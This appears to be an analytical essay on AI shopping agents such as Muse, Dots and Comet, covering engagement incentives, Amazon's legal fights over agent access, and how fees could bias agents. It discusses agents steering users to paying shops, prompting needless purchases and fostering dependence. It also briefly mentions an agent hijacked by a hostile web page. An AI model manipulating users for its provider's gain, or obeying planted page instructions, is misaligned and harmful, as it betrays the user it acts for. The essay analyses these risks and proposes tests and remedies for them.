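Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), addresses engagement more directly, saying that Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled.

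This is close to Kleinberg's distinction, with reflection in place of system 2. The person with five errands would pass this test, but the one who can't choose his own dinner might not. OpenAI's return visits are easy to count but don't show why people come back. Askell and colleagues ask the better question, but Anthropic would have to ask users directly because the answer isn't in server logs.

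Both companies are describing intentions, which their models don't always meet. In OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That score covers the whole document, so it is weak evidence about engagement in particular.

There is a larger gap between the model and the product. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model and not everything around it. A model could behave perfectly while the app sent a notification every morning to bring people back. Someone at the company decides how many notifications to send, and that person may have a growth target. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of growth, in a discussion that includes commerce and advertising. Reporting these numbers to investors and the public isn't dishonest,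 but it gives a company a reason to want more daily users, regardless of why they visit.

### Tasks worth doing oneself

The formula V − wT counts the user's time as a loss, which is plainly wrong for some tasks. Someone who delegates her Spanish exercises gets correct answers but learns no Spanish. Someone who lets an agent choose her father's birthday present may get a good present that she had no part in choosing.

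In the Spanish example, V depends on T. She wants to be able to speak the language, and she can learn only by spending the time. An agent that cuts her 40 minutes to four removes nearly all the value. It can still save her time outside the lesson by finding a teacher, booking the hour or printing the exercises.

An afternoon spent choosing a present is different, because she may enjoy it. That would lower w, which should be the value of an hour elsewhere minus the value of an hour on the task. If she values an hour elsewhere at $20 and an hour in a good bookshop at $25, then w is −$5, and a longer search leaves her better off. Her father may also care that she chose the present herself, which adds to V something no agent can supply.

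Browsing can also help people discover what they like. The live-events participants who could see a menu of event types made choices they valued more, partly because they didn't have to know beforehand what to ask for. A user who delegates choosing a holiday may save an hour but never learn that she would have preferred a holiday in the mountains.

The objection holds against an agent that tries to minimise the user's time on everything, but it doesn't show that time spent measures usefulness. A user who spends two hours with a language tutor may be making progress or may be stuck, and a better test is what she can say without help a month later. She may also enjoy an afternoon of looking for presents one year and find it a chore the next.

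The developers' documents allow for this. Askell and colleagues observe that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but that the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help people think through hard personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than give them an answer. In a Model Spec example, a maths tutor keeps offering hints to a pupil who demands the full solution, though here the model is following the developer's instructions rather than judging what is good for the pupil.

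An adult who asks an agent to write her Spanish homework is a harder case. She may be depriving herself of a chance to learn, or she may just need a certificate for a job where she won't use Spanish. Refusing would overrule her on a matter that is her own business, but doing the homework without asking might help her avoid something she wanted to do. When she first hands over this kind of task, the agent can ask whether she wants to practise or just have it finished. Answering takes her a few seconds, and the agent can remember what she said.

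She can divide the work of buying her father's birthday present. She chooses a book about sailing because he has been talking about boats all summer, and the agent finds a copy that will arrive by Thursday.

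## What websites lose and gain when the visitor is an agent

When the agent buys the sailing book, the bookshop gets an order but no visitor. If the user had come to the site herself, she might have noticed a book about knots, clicked on an advertisement or signed up for the newsletter. Some shops and publishers depend on these extras much more than others, and this difference largely explains which of them welcome agents.

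### What a visit earns

| Source of income | With a human visitor | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | Brands pay to put their products in front of her | The agent may ignore them |
| Impulse purchases | She sees a scarf next to the coat and adds it | The scarf is outside the agent's scope |
| Recommendations | She sees goods chosen to match her past orders | The agent may skip them or rely on them too much |
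| Loyalty | She remembers the shop and comes back | She may not notice which shop sold her the coat |

Websites lose the most in advertising. In the mock shop described earlier, agents chose "Sponsored" products less often and products the shop itself recommended more often. So a shop can still influence an agent through its own recommendations, but brands have less reason to pay for a place on the page.

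Suppose 1,000 people visit an online clothes shop and 30 of them buy a coat. The shop makes $40 on each coat, another $15 from each of the ten buyers who add a scarf, and $100 from brands that advertise on the site, for a total of $1,450. Agents that buy only coats would have to buy about 36 per 1,000 visits to match this.

They could easily do better. If each agent compared 20 similar shops and bought from one, the average shop would sell 50 coats per 1,000 visits and earn $2,000. But an agent that compares 20 shops pushes prices down more than a person who looks at three. If that cut the shop's profit by $15 a coat, the 50 coats would earn only $1,250.

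The result also depends on where the agent stops. If it compares coats and then sends the user to the shop's page, the user can still see the scarf and the advertisements.

A publisher that relies on advertising has no product to sell to the user, so if an agent reads its restaurant guide and tells her where to eat, the publisher pays to serve the page and earns nothing. Subscriptions are safer because the user pays whether she or her agent does the reading. But an agent can use her subscription to read far more articles than she would. The New York Times is among the companies whose terms restrict automated access, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026).

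### Competing for selection

If agents choose the goods, sellers have a reason to spend less on attracting people's attention and more on what makes agents choose them, such as complete product data, low prices and reliable delivery. Rothschild and colleagues expect a shift like this. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will direct attention according to goals that users endorse on reflection, rather than whatever keeps them on a platform.

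So far, the shift mostly affects the search for products. PYMNTS reported that far more consumers would let an agent compare products than let it buy one on its own. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* also describes people using agents for research and then deciding for themselves, though it gives no figures. A product such as a coat therefore has to get onto the agent's shortlist and then appeal to the person who reads it. Photographs and a familiar brand still matter at the second step.

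The evidence on agents' choices is less encouraging. In the experiments described earlier, agents favoured early offers and certain positions on the page, and sellers' agents kept rewriting product descriptions. A shop can win sales in these ways without selling a better coat. Shops have begun competing to be chosen by agents as well as for people's attention, and the new competition may not reward quality any more reliably.

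When an agent visits a website for its user, whoever runs the agent gains power. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes a fight over who will control the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer. Amazon and Shopify have responded in opposite ways.

### Amazon's block and Shopify's open checkout

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta refused to remove Amazon's shop from the agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that users saw a notice saying an unauthorised agent was violating conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

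Amazon complained that Meta had never said Muse would visit the shop, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Both statements can be true, because Meta's system stores the passwords out of the model's reach. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised pages and offer people products without regard to their shopping history. This may be a loss for customers and is certainly one for Amazon, which took in about $56 billion from advertising in 2024.

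Amazon runs its own agents. In May 2026 it built an assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar, where the assistant appears by default, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Another tool, Buy for Me, buys goods for Amazon's customers from other companies' websites.

Some of those companies hadn't agreed to take part. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, began receiving orders from addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Amazon had copied her product listings. She didn't mind at first, because she was getting customers, but then people began to complain. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a supplier that received dozens of orders for a stress ball it didn't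 sell. Amazon replied that the programme brings businesses new customers and that they can leave it by email.

Amazon now says that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. By that standard it has a fair complaint against Meta, which refused to leave when asked. Amazon told reporters that its own agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon's complaint that Meta never told it in advance is weaker, since Amazon hadn't asked Burzio either.

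Shopify has opened its carts and checkouts to outside agents, including through WebMCP. It earns money from shops' subscriptions and fees on their sales, so it makes money from an agent's order much as it does from any other. A customer who finishes the purchase on the shop's own page may also still see the scarf. Shopify doesn't open its checkout to anonymous agents. Like Amazon, it wants agents to identify themselves, but it lets them shop once they do, whereas Amazon still keeps them out.

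Amazon is in a strong position to block agents. It accounts for nearly 40% of US online spending, and 90% of its shoppers begin their searches on its site, according to Modern Retail (2025). A small coat shop needs shoppers to find it, and if it blocked agents, they would list its competitors instead. Amazon's advantage could shrink if people got used to starting with an agent, because an agent that can't enter Amazon would be likely to send them to other stores.

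In September, Amazon said it was in direct talks with Meta. The two companies don't appear to have announced an agreement since.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is older. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent that can shop for her. According to Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's shop, and repeated this afterwards.

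The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to identify its agent in the string. A string that did so would have let Amazon block the agent. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon had blocked the agent once.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, in The Indian Express, reports that Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep Comet out because agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon while the case continued. She relied on Power Ventures, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User,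 Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, an appeals court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, although Facebook's users had agreed to the messages.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. When a Comet user asks for a coat, her browser requests the page from Amazon. The agent sends screenshots from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

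The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court treated the agent as a tool, not a person, and concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help. It added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users liable as accomplices. The Knight Institute had warned the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that the same reading would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools.

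Smith was also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon said the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method. The court called a worse shopping experience an abstract harm, and said it was also unclear how far users would hold the agent responsible, since they had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks in the declaration from Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

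The narrow ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other kinds of law, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service.

Muse may be one of the cases the court left open. It runs on a virtual machine in a data centre, so its requests to a shop don't come from the user's computer. Perplexity's argument that its own machines never contact Amazon's might not work for Meta, or for OpenAI's Dots. A court could still decide that the user controls the virtual machine and so is the one accessing the shop.

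On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another Amazon request to block Perplexity, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Constantin notes that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

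In the latest ruling, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads continue (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). At this stage a judge decides only whether a claim could succeed if the alleged facts are true, so Amazon still has to prove those facts.

### The case for a right to delegate

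The Ninth Circuit decided who accesses a website but did not decide whether websites should have to let agents in. Two papers from July 2026 address that larger question.

Pattison and colleagues argue from what the user is already allowed to do. If she may buy a coat from her account, an agent that buys it for her is using her right on her behalf, much as a human assistant would, and claims no right of its own. They conclude that there should be a strong presumption against blocking the agent. They add that agents should disclose their purpose and who authorised them, platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and any restriction should address a concrete harm by the mildest available means.

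These duties depend on one another. Under the present rules, a shop may block an agent at once if it identifies itself, while an agent that imitates a human customer gets its user the coat. Requiring agents to identify themselves is fair to them only if shops can't block them for it without good reason.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a narrower right. The user must be able to withdraw it, and the agent must act as her representative and do nothing in the account that she couldn't do herself. The right covers only how she uses the account, by hand or through a program. It doesn't include scraping, bypassing tests that check whether a visitor is human, or ignoring limits on how often a program may visit.

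They then use an economic model to examine who should control access. If the platform controls it, the platform can wait until an agent's maker has invested and then demand a share of the gains. Suppose a maker could spend $10 million making its agent reliable at one large shop, and this would bring the maker and its users $16 million. If the shop could then take half of that by threatening to block the agent, the maker and its users would lose $2 million on the project. Expecting this, the maker wouldn't invest, and a net gain of $6 million would be lost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

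Full user control has the opposite problem. Suppose $2 million of extra security would prevent $5 million of fraud, but the agent's maker would bear only $1 million of that loss. The maker would have no financial reason to pay for the security, even though it is worth having.

Zhang and Xu propose a compromise called certified delegation. A platform couldn't refuse an agent just for being automated if the agent met standards for authorisation, security, record-keeping and visit frequency. It could still refuse any other agent. In their simulations, this arrangement wastes less than either extreme. But they chose the input values as illustrations, so the simulations show how the argument works and can't be used to estimate the gain at Amazon.

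### When a platform has good reason to refuse

Security is the platforms' most familiar objection. An agent that misreads a hostile page can misuse the account it is signed in to, as Brave's test of Comet showed, and the shop may have to deal with the resulting orders. Agents also handle private data, and two Comet users allege in a proposed class action that the browser recorded which websites they visited after they had switched off collection, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. Nobody has proved this in court, and even if it is true, it is a better reason to exclude agents that fail a privacy standard than to exclude all agents.

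The cost of serving an agent depends on how many pages it loads. An agent that opens 30 pages to buy a coat costs the shop about as much as a careful customer. One that checks the price every minute for a month makes 43,200 visits, compared with 720 if it checks every hour. Pattison and colleagues describe two relevant court cases. In 2000, a court stopped an auction site's crawler that made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003, California's highest court rejected a similar claim by Intel over mass emails, because they hadn't damaged or impaired its computers. A shop therefore has a stronger case against constant checking than against a single purchase, and limiting the number of visits would usually be enough to solve the problem.

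Fraud is harder to distinguish from honest use when the visitor is an agent. Shops detect stolen accounts partly by looking for logins from unfamiliar computers and unusually fast checkouts. An agent running in a data centre may show both signs even though the customer has approved what it does. A signed identity would help the shop tell such an agent from a thief, so fraud is a much stronger objection to agents that hide than to those that identify themselves.

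The argument from investment is that a platform pays for its reviews, articles and recommendations with income from human visitors, and agents use them without providing that income. A shop that makes $40 on the coat has already had a return, but a publisher gets none when an agent reads its restaurant guide for free. If the publisher offers the guide free to people because they will see advertisements, it is doubtful that the user was ever entitled to send an agent that won't see them. The argument for delegation depends on the user having a right to use the guide whether or not she visits in person, and when a service is free, that right is often what is in dispute.

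Delegation can also harm people who never agreed to it. A buyer who is allowed two concert tickets could send an agent that tries to buy them every second from the moment sales open. She stays within the limit, but people who click by hand lose their chance. On a social network, a user's right to read friends' messages doesn't clearly include a right to pass them all to another company. Zhang and Xu likewise find platform control more attractive where privacy or harm to third parties matters most, and delegation more attractive where most of the value comes from the agent's skill and the user's effort in setting it up.

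The case for a right to delegate is therefore strongest for an ordinary purchase from the user's own account, provided the agent identifies itself and doesn't overload the site, but Amazon refuses agents this access. Even if agents were certified, there would still be a dispute over who sets the standard. A large shop could demand tests that only its own agent passes, while a certifier paid by agent makers might approve almost anything. The proposed AI AGENT Act would have the FTC, which has no stake in who makes the sale, register agents and hear appeals.

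## How agents earn money, and what that does to their behaviour

If shops pay the company behind an agent for sales, that company can earn more when the agent picks one product over another. The user usually can't see why the agent picked it.

A provider can charge users a subscription or a fee based on how much work the agent does. It can also charge sellers for advertising, or charge them a transaction fee when the agent makes a sale.

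| Source of income | The provider earns more when | Where the user's interest differs |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | She keeps paying and the agent uses little computing | She wants a thorough search, and may want to cancel |
| Usage charges | The agent does more work | She wants the same result with less work |
| Transaction fee | She buys more, at higher prices, from sellers who pay | She may do better to buy elsewhere or not at all |
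| Advertising | She sees more offers, and the provider knows more about her | She wants few interruptions and some privacy |

### Subscriptions and usage charges

With a flat subscription, the provider earns the same whichever shop the user buys from, so it has no reason to favour one, but it does have a reason to save on computing. Suppose each shop the agent checks costs the provider 10 cents, and a user who pays $20 a month runs 15 searches in that time. Checking 20 shops per search would cost $30, more than the subscription brings in, while checking three would cost $4.50. If the agent checks only three, the user still gets a reasonable product but never learns about the other 17 shops.

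The provider also has to persuade the subscriber to renew. Casey Newton, a journalist who tested a Dot at its launch, estimated that it did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his effort, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If a subscriber values her time at $20 an hour, the 1.75 hours saved are worth $35. Saving that much once a month would justify a $20 subscription, but a $100 subscription would require it three times a month. This is one person's guess after limited testing, but any subscriber can make the same calculation and cancel if the agent isn't worth its price.

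Usage charges reverse the incentive, because the provider earns more when the agent reads more pages or starts more sub-agents. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected, users often complained about agents that kept running without making progress. Under usage charges, such an agent would cost the user money and bring the provider income. A subscription with a usage limit has partly the same effect, since a user who reaches the limit may move to a more expensive plan.

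Muse's free version also has a limit, but a generous one. The investor newsletter UncoverAlpha (2026), in *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram*, puts it at 100 million tokens a week (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It calculates that this much use would cost about $155 a week, or roughly $8,000 a year, at Meta's list price for other companies. Few people will come near the limit, and Meta's own costs are presumably lower than its list price, but someone other than the free user still has to pay those costs.

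### A 3% fee on a $200 purchase

Suppose two shops sell the same coat, but only one pays the agent's provider 3% of each sale. If the agent buys the coat there for $200, the provider earns $6.

| Price at the paying shop | Price at the other shop | Provider gains by steering | User loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | $6 | Nothing |
| $200 | $195 | $6 | $5 |
| $200 | $160 | $6 | $40 |

The provider gains the same amount in every row, so the size of the fee doesn't limit the harm. At worst, the user loses almost $7 for every dollar the provider earns.

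The provider may hold back for fear of losing her as a customer. If *d* is the chance that she notices and leaves, and the provider expects to earn $120 from her in future, steering pays only when 6 > 120*d*, or when *d* is below 5%. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research company Gartner, says in Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* that "it won't take much buyer's remorse to sour people on the experience." But she can't regret missing a $160 coat if she never saw it.

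Steering can happen without anyone planning it. If a company tests two versions of its agent and keeps the one that earns more per user, it may end up with the one that favours shops that pay fees. Favouring those shops may also help the user, because they may have a structured checkout, so fewer orders fail. If a competing shop's checkout fails 10 percentage points more often, and each failure wastes $20 worth of the user's time, the more reliable shop is worth $2 more to her. That would justify paying slightly more there, but not $40 more.

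Charging every shop the same 3% commission would remove the reason to favour one over another. The provider would still earn $6 on a $200 coat, $3.60 on a $120 coat and nothing if the agent told the user to have her old one repaired. A fixed fee of $2 per order would also remove the reason to prefer expensive goods, but the provider would still earn money only if the user bought something.

Companies that rank products for others have steered customers before. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service prominently in search results and demoting rival services. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google was promoting its own service rather than collecting fees from a favoured shop, but like an agent, it controlled what people saw first.

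### What Zuckerberg told investors

Zuckerberg said on Meta's October 2026 earnings call that Muse had gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada since its launch, and that around 25% used it daily, according to Asianet Newsable. AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* words the second figure differently, reporting that about 25% of the people who set up an agent use it on any given day. That would be about 2.5 million people, though not necessarily the same ones each day.

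Zuckerberg said Muse had started at more than twice the level of Threads, Meta's text-based social network. Marketing Brew also cites an outside estimate by the research company Sensor Tower that 23% of Muse's users were still active after 14 days, against an average of 16% for rivals including ChatGPT and Claude. Even so, most people who tried Muse apparently weren't using it two weeks later. All of these figures measure engagement and don't show how useful Muse was to its users.

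Shopping was the most common use, followed by personal productivity. Reports of the call disagree about how much people spent:

- More than a quarter of users average over $200 a purchase, in Asianet Newsable's account.
- Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* applies that quarter only to active users who buy things through Muse.
- Marketing Brew has more than a quarter of users shopping with Muse, with an average purchase above $200.
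- Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* gives an average of $200 per purchase and no share of users.

The difference affects any estimate of Meta's income. If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase, they spent $500 million, and a 3% fee would have brought Meta $15 million. If the figure means a quarter of buyers, most buyers average $200 or less, and nobody outside Meta knows how many buyers there are. The safest conclusion is that some people trust Muse with fairly large purchases.

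Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee on the transactions it handles. Heavy users and those who want the most advanced models will pay for a subscription. Zuckerberg had earlier described the fee as a very small cut, according to UncoverAlpha, and said Muse should pay for itself by helping people earn and save money.

His forecast for investors is harder to reconcile with a very small cut. Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from the average American user of its existing apps, and he expects Muse to earn even more. At 3%, Meta would earn $300 from a user who spent $10,000 a year, which is far more than the average American spends in online shops. That user would have to make a $200 purchase almost every week. With a 10% fee, 15 such purchases a year would be enough, and a subscription of $20 a month would bring in $240 a year without any purchases.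 To meet the forecast, Meta will need many subscribers, higher fees or users who buy a lot through Muse, and the last two could easily work against the user.

For now, Muse costs more than it earns. Zuckerberg hopes to make it at least ten times more cost-efficient within a year. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* calls significant revenue from Muse "almost purely theoretical" and cites a Deutsche Bank analyst whose forecasts for 2030 range from $2.4 billion to $36 billion. In October Meta was still planning the tools to charge businesses. The idea that Muse would steer users towards shops that pay was therefore a prediction based on Meta's incentives, and no one had observed it happening.

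### Meta's promise about advertising

Meta promises that Muse doesn't share a person's conversations, or the data on their virtual machine, with its advertising systems. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) points out that until the Confidential VM arrives, this is a company policy and not a technical property of the system. Meta could change or break the policy without the user being able to tell.

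Meta's other AI products have different rules. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and recommendations people see, as Roytburg (2025) reported when the company announced the change. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) explains that Facebook collects information including prompts, replies and the actions people request, as well as what others tell the AI about them. Meta's Mac app, released in August 2026, falls under a privacy policy that lets the company use shared data to target ads, even data from a business's Google account, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). A user who tells Meta AI she is looking for a coat may therefore see coats on Instagram, but telling Muse the same thing shouldn't have that effect.

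She might see them anyway after Muse buys the coat. Many online shops report purchases to Meta through its tracking tools, so they can measure how well their ads work. The promise covers conversations and the virtual machine, but doesn't mention what a shop reports.

Keeping data away from the advertising systems also doesn't prevent steering. Muse has the user's size, budget and taste, so it could favour a paying shop without sending anything to another part of Meta. Encryption wouldn't prevent this either, because Meta would still write the software that chooses the coat.

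The shops that would pay Muse's fees may well be Meta's advertisers too. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of the $64.2 billion that Meta's apps earned in the third quarter of 2026, according to AdExchanger. A version of Muse for small businesses helps them find customers and improve their advertisements. TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg teases agentic commerce tools and major AI rollout in 2026* reported that, before Muse launched, Zuckerberg told investors that new shopping tools would find products "from the businesses in our catalog". An agent that searched only such a catalogue could rank every product in it fairly and still miss a cheaper coat sold elsewhere. Muse can search other websites, but the remark suggests that Meta might prefer it to find products in the catalogue.

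### Dots, checkout fees and advertisements

OpenAI's income from Dots is simpler, since everyone who uses one pays for a ChatGPT plan. That gives the company less reason to steer purchases, but it also has experience with the other business models.

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some shops inside ChatGPT. The shop paid a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said that it didn't favour Instant Checkout products in search results. If several shops sold the same product, however, it could consider whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. A shop that paid the fee could therefore gain an advantage over one that didn't. OpenAI's stated reason was convenience, which may be genuine, but users couldn't tell whether the fee also played a part. OpenAI scaled Instant Checkout back in 2026, and its terms may not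 apply to ChatGPT Wallet.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads for American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads, to keep them from influencing answers and not to sell conversations to advertisers. Personal users need a Plus or Pro plan for a Dot, and both plans were to stay free of ads.

This arrangement may not last if OpenAI wants many more users. Altman told reporters at the launch of Dots to expect a product for billions of people someday, according to Newsroom America. Most of those people wouldn't pay $20 a month. OpenAI would have to make the agent much cheaper to run or find someone else to pay for it, perhaps the shops and advertisers it already works with.

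### Reminders and prompts to buy

An agent that finishes errands quickly gives its provider little of the user's attention, but an unprompted suggestion can bring her back. Meta's launch graphic for Muse included the message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?"

A useful reminder is about something the user asked for or already has to deal with, and it helps her even if she spends nothing. "You can return the coat until Friday" is a reminder, even though the provider might lose its fee if she acts on it. "Coats like yours are 20% off today" is a prompt to buy, because it is useful only if she wants another coat. The Halloween message is partly both, because the date may help a parent who had forgotten it, but the only action it offers is a purchase. Muse could instead ask whether last year's costumes still fit.

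Suggestions also take up the user's time. If she spends 20 seconds a day on one, she loses ten minutes a month, worth $3.33 at $20 an hour. She still gains overall if one of the month's thirty suggestions saves her $10, but not if none is useful. A company that counts return visits would record thirty in either case. If it charged a 3% fee on purchases, it would also earn $1.80 if one suggestion led her to buy $60 of costumes she didn't need.

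Muse has a tab for such ideas. UncoverAlpha reports that the agent can also learn from anonymised information about all its users, so it could suggest tasks that similar people found helpful. This would be useful to someone who doesn't know what to delegate. But if Meta judged suggestions by how many people accept them, it would favour those that appeal to impulses, the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. A better test would withhold suggestions from a random group of users, then compare how much each group spent and how many purchases they returned or regretted.

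Muse and Dots both make unprompted suggestions. These may lead people to buy things they don't need, but so far that is only a prediction. Some chat products, such as companion apps, do pressure users to stay. Whether an agent will do the same depends on what its provider rewards. If the provider measures only whether users open notifications, an opened notification about a sale counts as much as one about a cancelled flight.

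### Dependence and the cost of leaving

Switching costs are the time, money and trouble of moving to another provider. Dependence is a different problem, in which the user can no longer manage comfortably without any agent. Someone who hasn't compared prices for two years may stop noticing bad ones, and would then be easier to steer.

If a user needs three hours to set up her preferences, permissions and scheduled jobs with a new provider, and her time is worth $20 an hour, switching costs her $60. Over the next year, she gains by switching only if a rival agent is worth over $5 a month more to her than her current one. Her current provider could use that margin to steer three purchases at a loss to her of $20 each. It could also use the margin to charge more or run a cheaper model.

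People have already connected important accounts to Muse. According to Cadena 3, Zuckerberg said that Plaid, which links payment apps to bank accounts, told Meta it had never seen similar activity on any other service. He also described a planned "Muse network", in which different people's agents would work together. That could make it easy to arrange a dinner for eight, but a user whose seven friends all had Muse would lose this convenience by choosing another agent.

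Zuckerberg reported that retention among Muse's earliest adopters had improved the longer they used it. They may have learned which tasks it does well, or found it increasingly inconvenient to leave. The dissatisfied users may also have already left. Less than two months of data can't show that people had become dependent on the agent. Researchers could test for dependence by asking long-term users to do without their agent for a week and measuring how well they manage their errands.

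### Disclosure and a duty of loyalty

The simplest remedy for steering is to tell the user about the fee, for example by showing "Meta earns $6 from this sale" on the approval screen, but this can make things worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

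A price comparison would help the user more than a notice that only discloses the fee. If she sees that a coat costs $200 at this shop, which pays a fee, and $160 at another, which doesn't, she can choose without guessing how much the fee influenced the agent. The provider still decides which alternative to show, so it could leave out the cheapest one.

A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put the user's interest before its own. In American agency law, a human buying agent already has this duty and may not keep a seller's commission without the client's consent. It is unclear whether the rule applies to a company whose program does the buying, since the law traditionally treats programs as tools. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would settle this for the agents it covers by forbidding them to benefit at the user's expense. The draft would probably allow the $6 fee when both shops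 charge $200, but collecting the fee would be much harder to justify when the user could have bought the same coat for $160.

Disloyalty is hard to prove because the provider could say that the more expensive shop delivered faster or had a better returns policy, and for any single purchase this might be true. American stockbrokers have a comparable duty. They may accept payment from the firms they send customers' orders to, but they must seek the best terms reasonably available. Regulators can check a share trade against market prices at the time. The same check could work when a user asks for a particular model of headphones, but it would work less well for a vague request such as "a good coat".

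### Testing recommendations and moving memory

Independent testers could check whether an agent steers users towards shops that pay a fee. They would give it the same request repeatedly, with two shops that differ only in whether they pay, and stop each time at the approval screen. An agent with no preference should choose each shop about half the time. If its true rate of choosing the paying shop were 55%, the testers would need about 800 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

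They could also measure the bias in money by raising the paying shop's price in steps, as Buecheler and colleagues did for sellers' claims. A loyal agent should stop choosing that shop as soon as it charges more without offering anything extra. The extra price that a steered agent still accepts would show how much the fee could cost the user.

Both tests require the provider to tell at least the testers which shops pay it. They would also need test accounts with realistic histories, because a provider might steer only people who rarely check prices. Each major update would need a new test, since a change of model can change what an agent chooses. This remedy still deserves priority over a duty of loyalty alone, because without such evidence a regulator could seldom show that a provider had broken the duty.

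Portable memory would lower switching costs by letting the user export her sizes, preferences and scheduled jobs in a form that another company's agent could read. If this cut the move from three hours to 15 minutes, the cost would fall from $60 to $5, and over a year she would gain by leaving if her current agent were more than 42 cents a month worse. European data protection law already gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the data they have provided to a company. That right generally doesn't cover the company's inferences from the data, such as a guess that she prefers wool, although those may be what makes an agent useful.

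The exported file shouldn't include passwords or permissions, because anyone who obtained it could use the user's accounts. She would have to give them to the new provider separately. The file might also mention a friend's medical condition, so she should be able to remove such notes before they reach another company without the friend's knowledge. Moving would protect her from steering only if the new provider earned its money differently or submitted to stricter tests.
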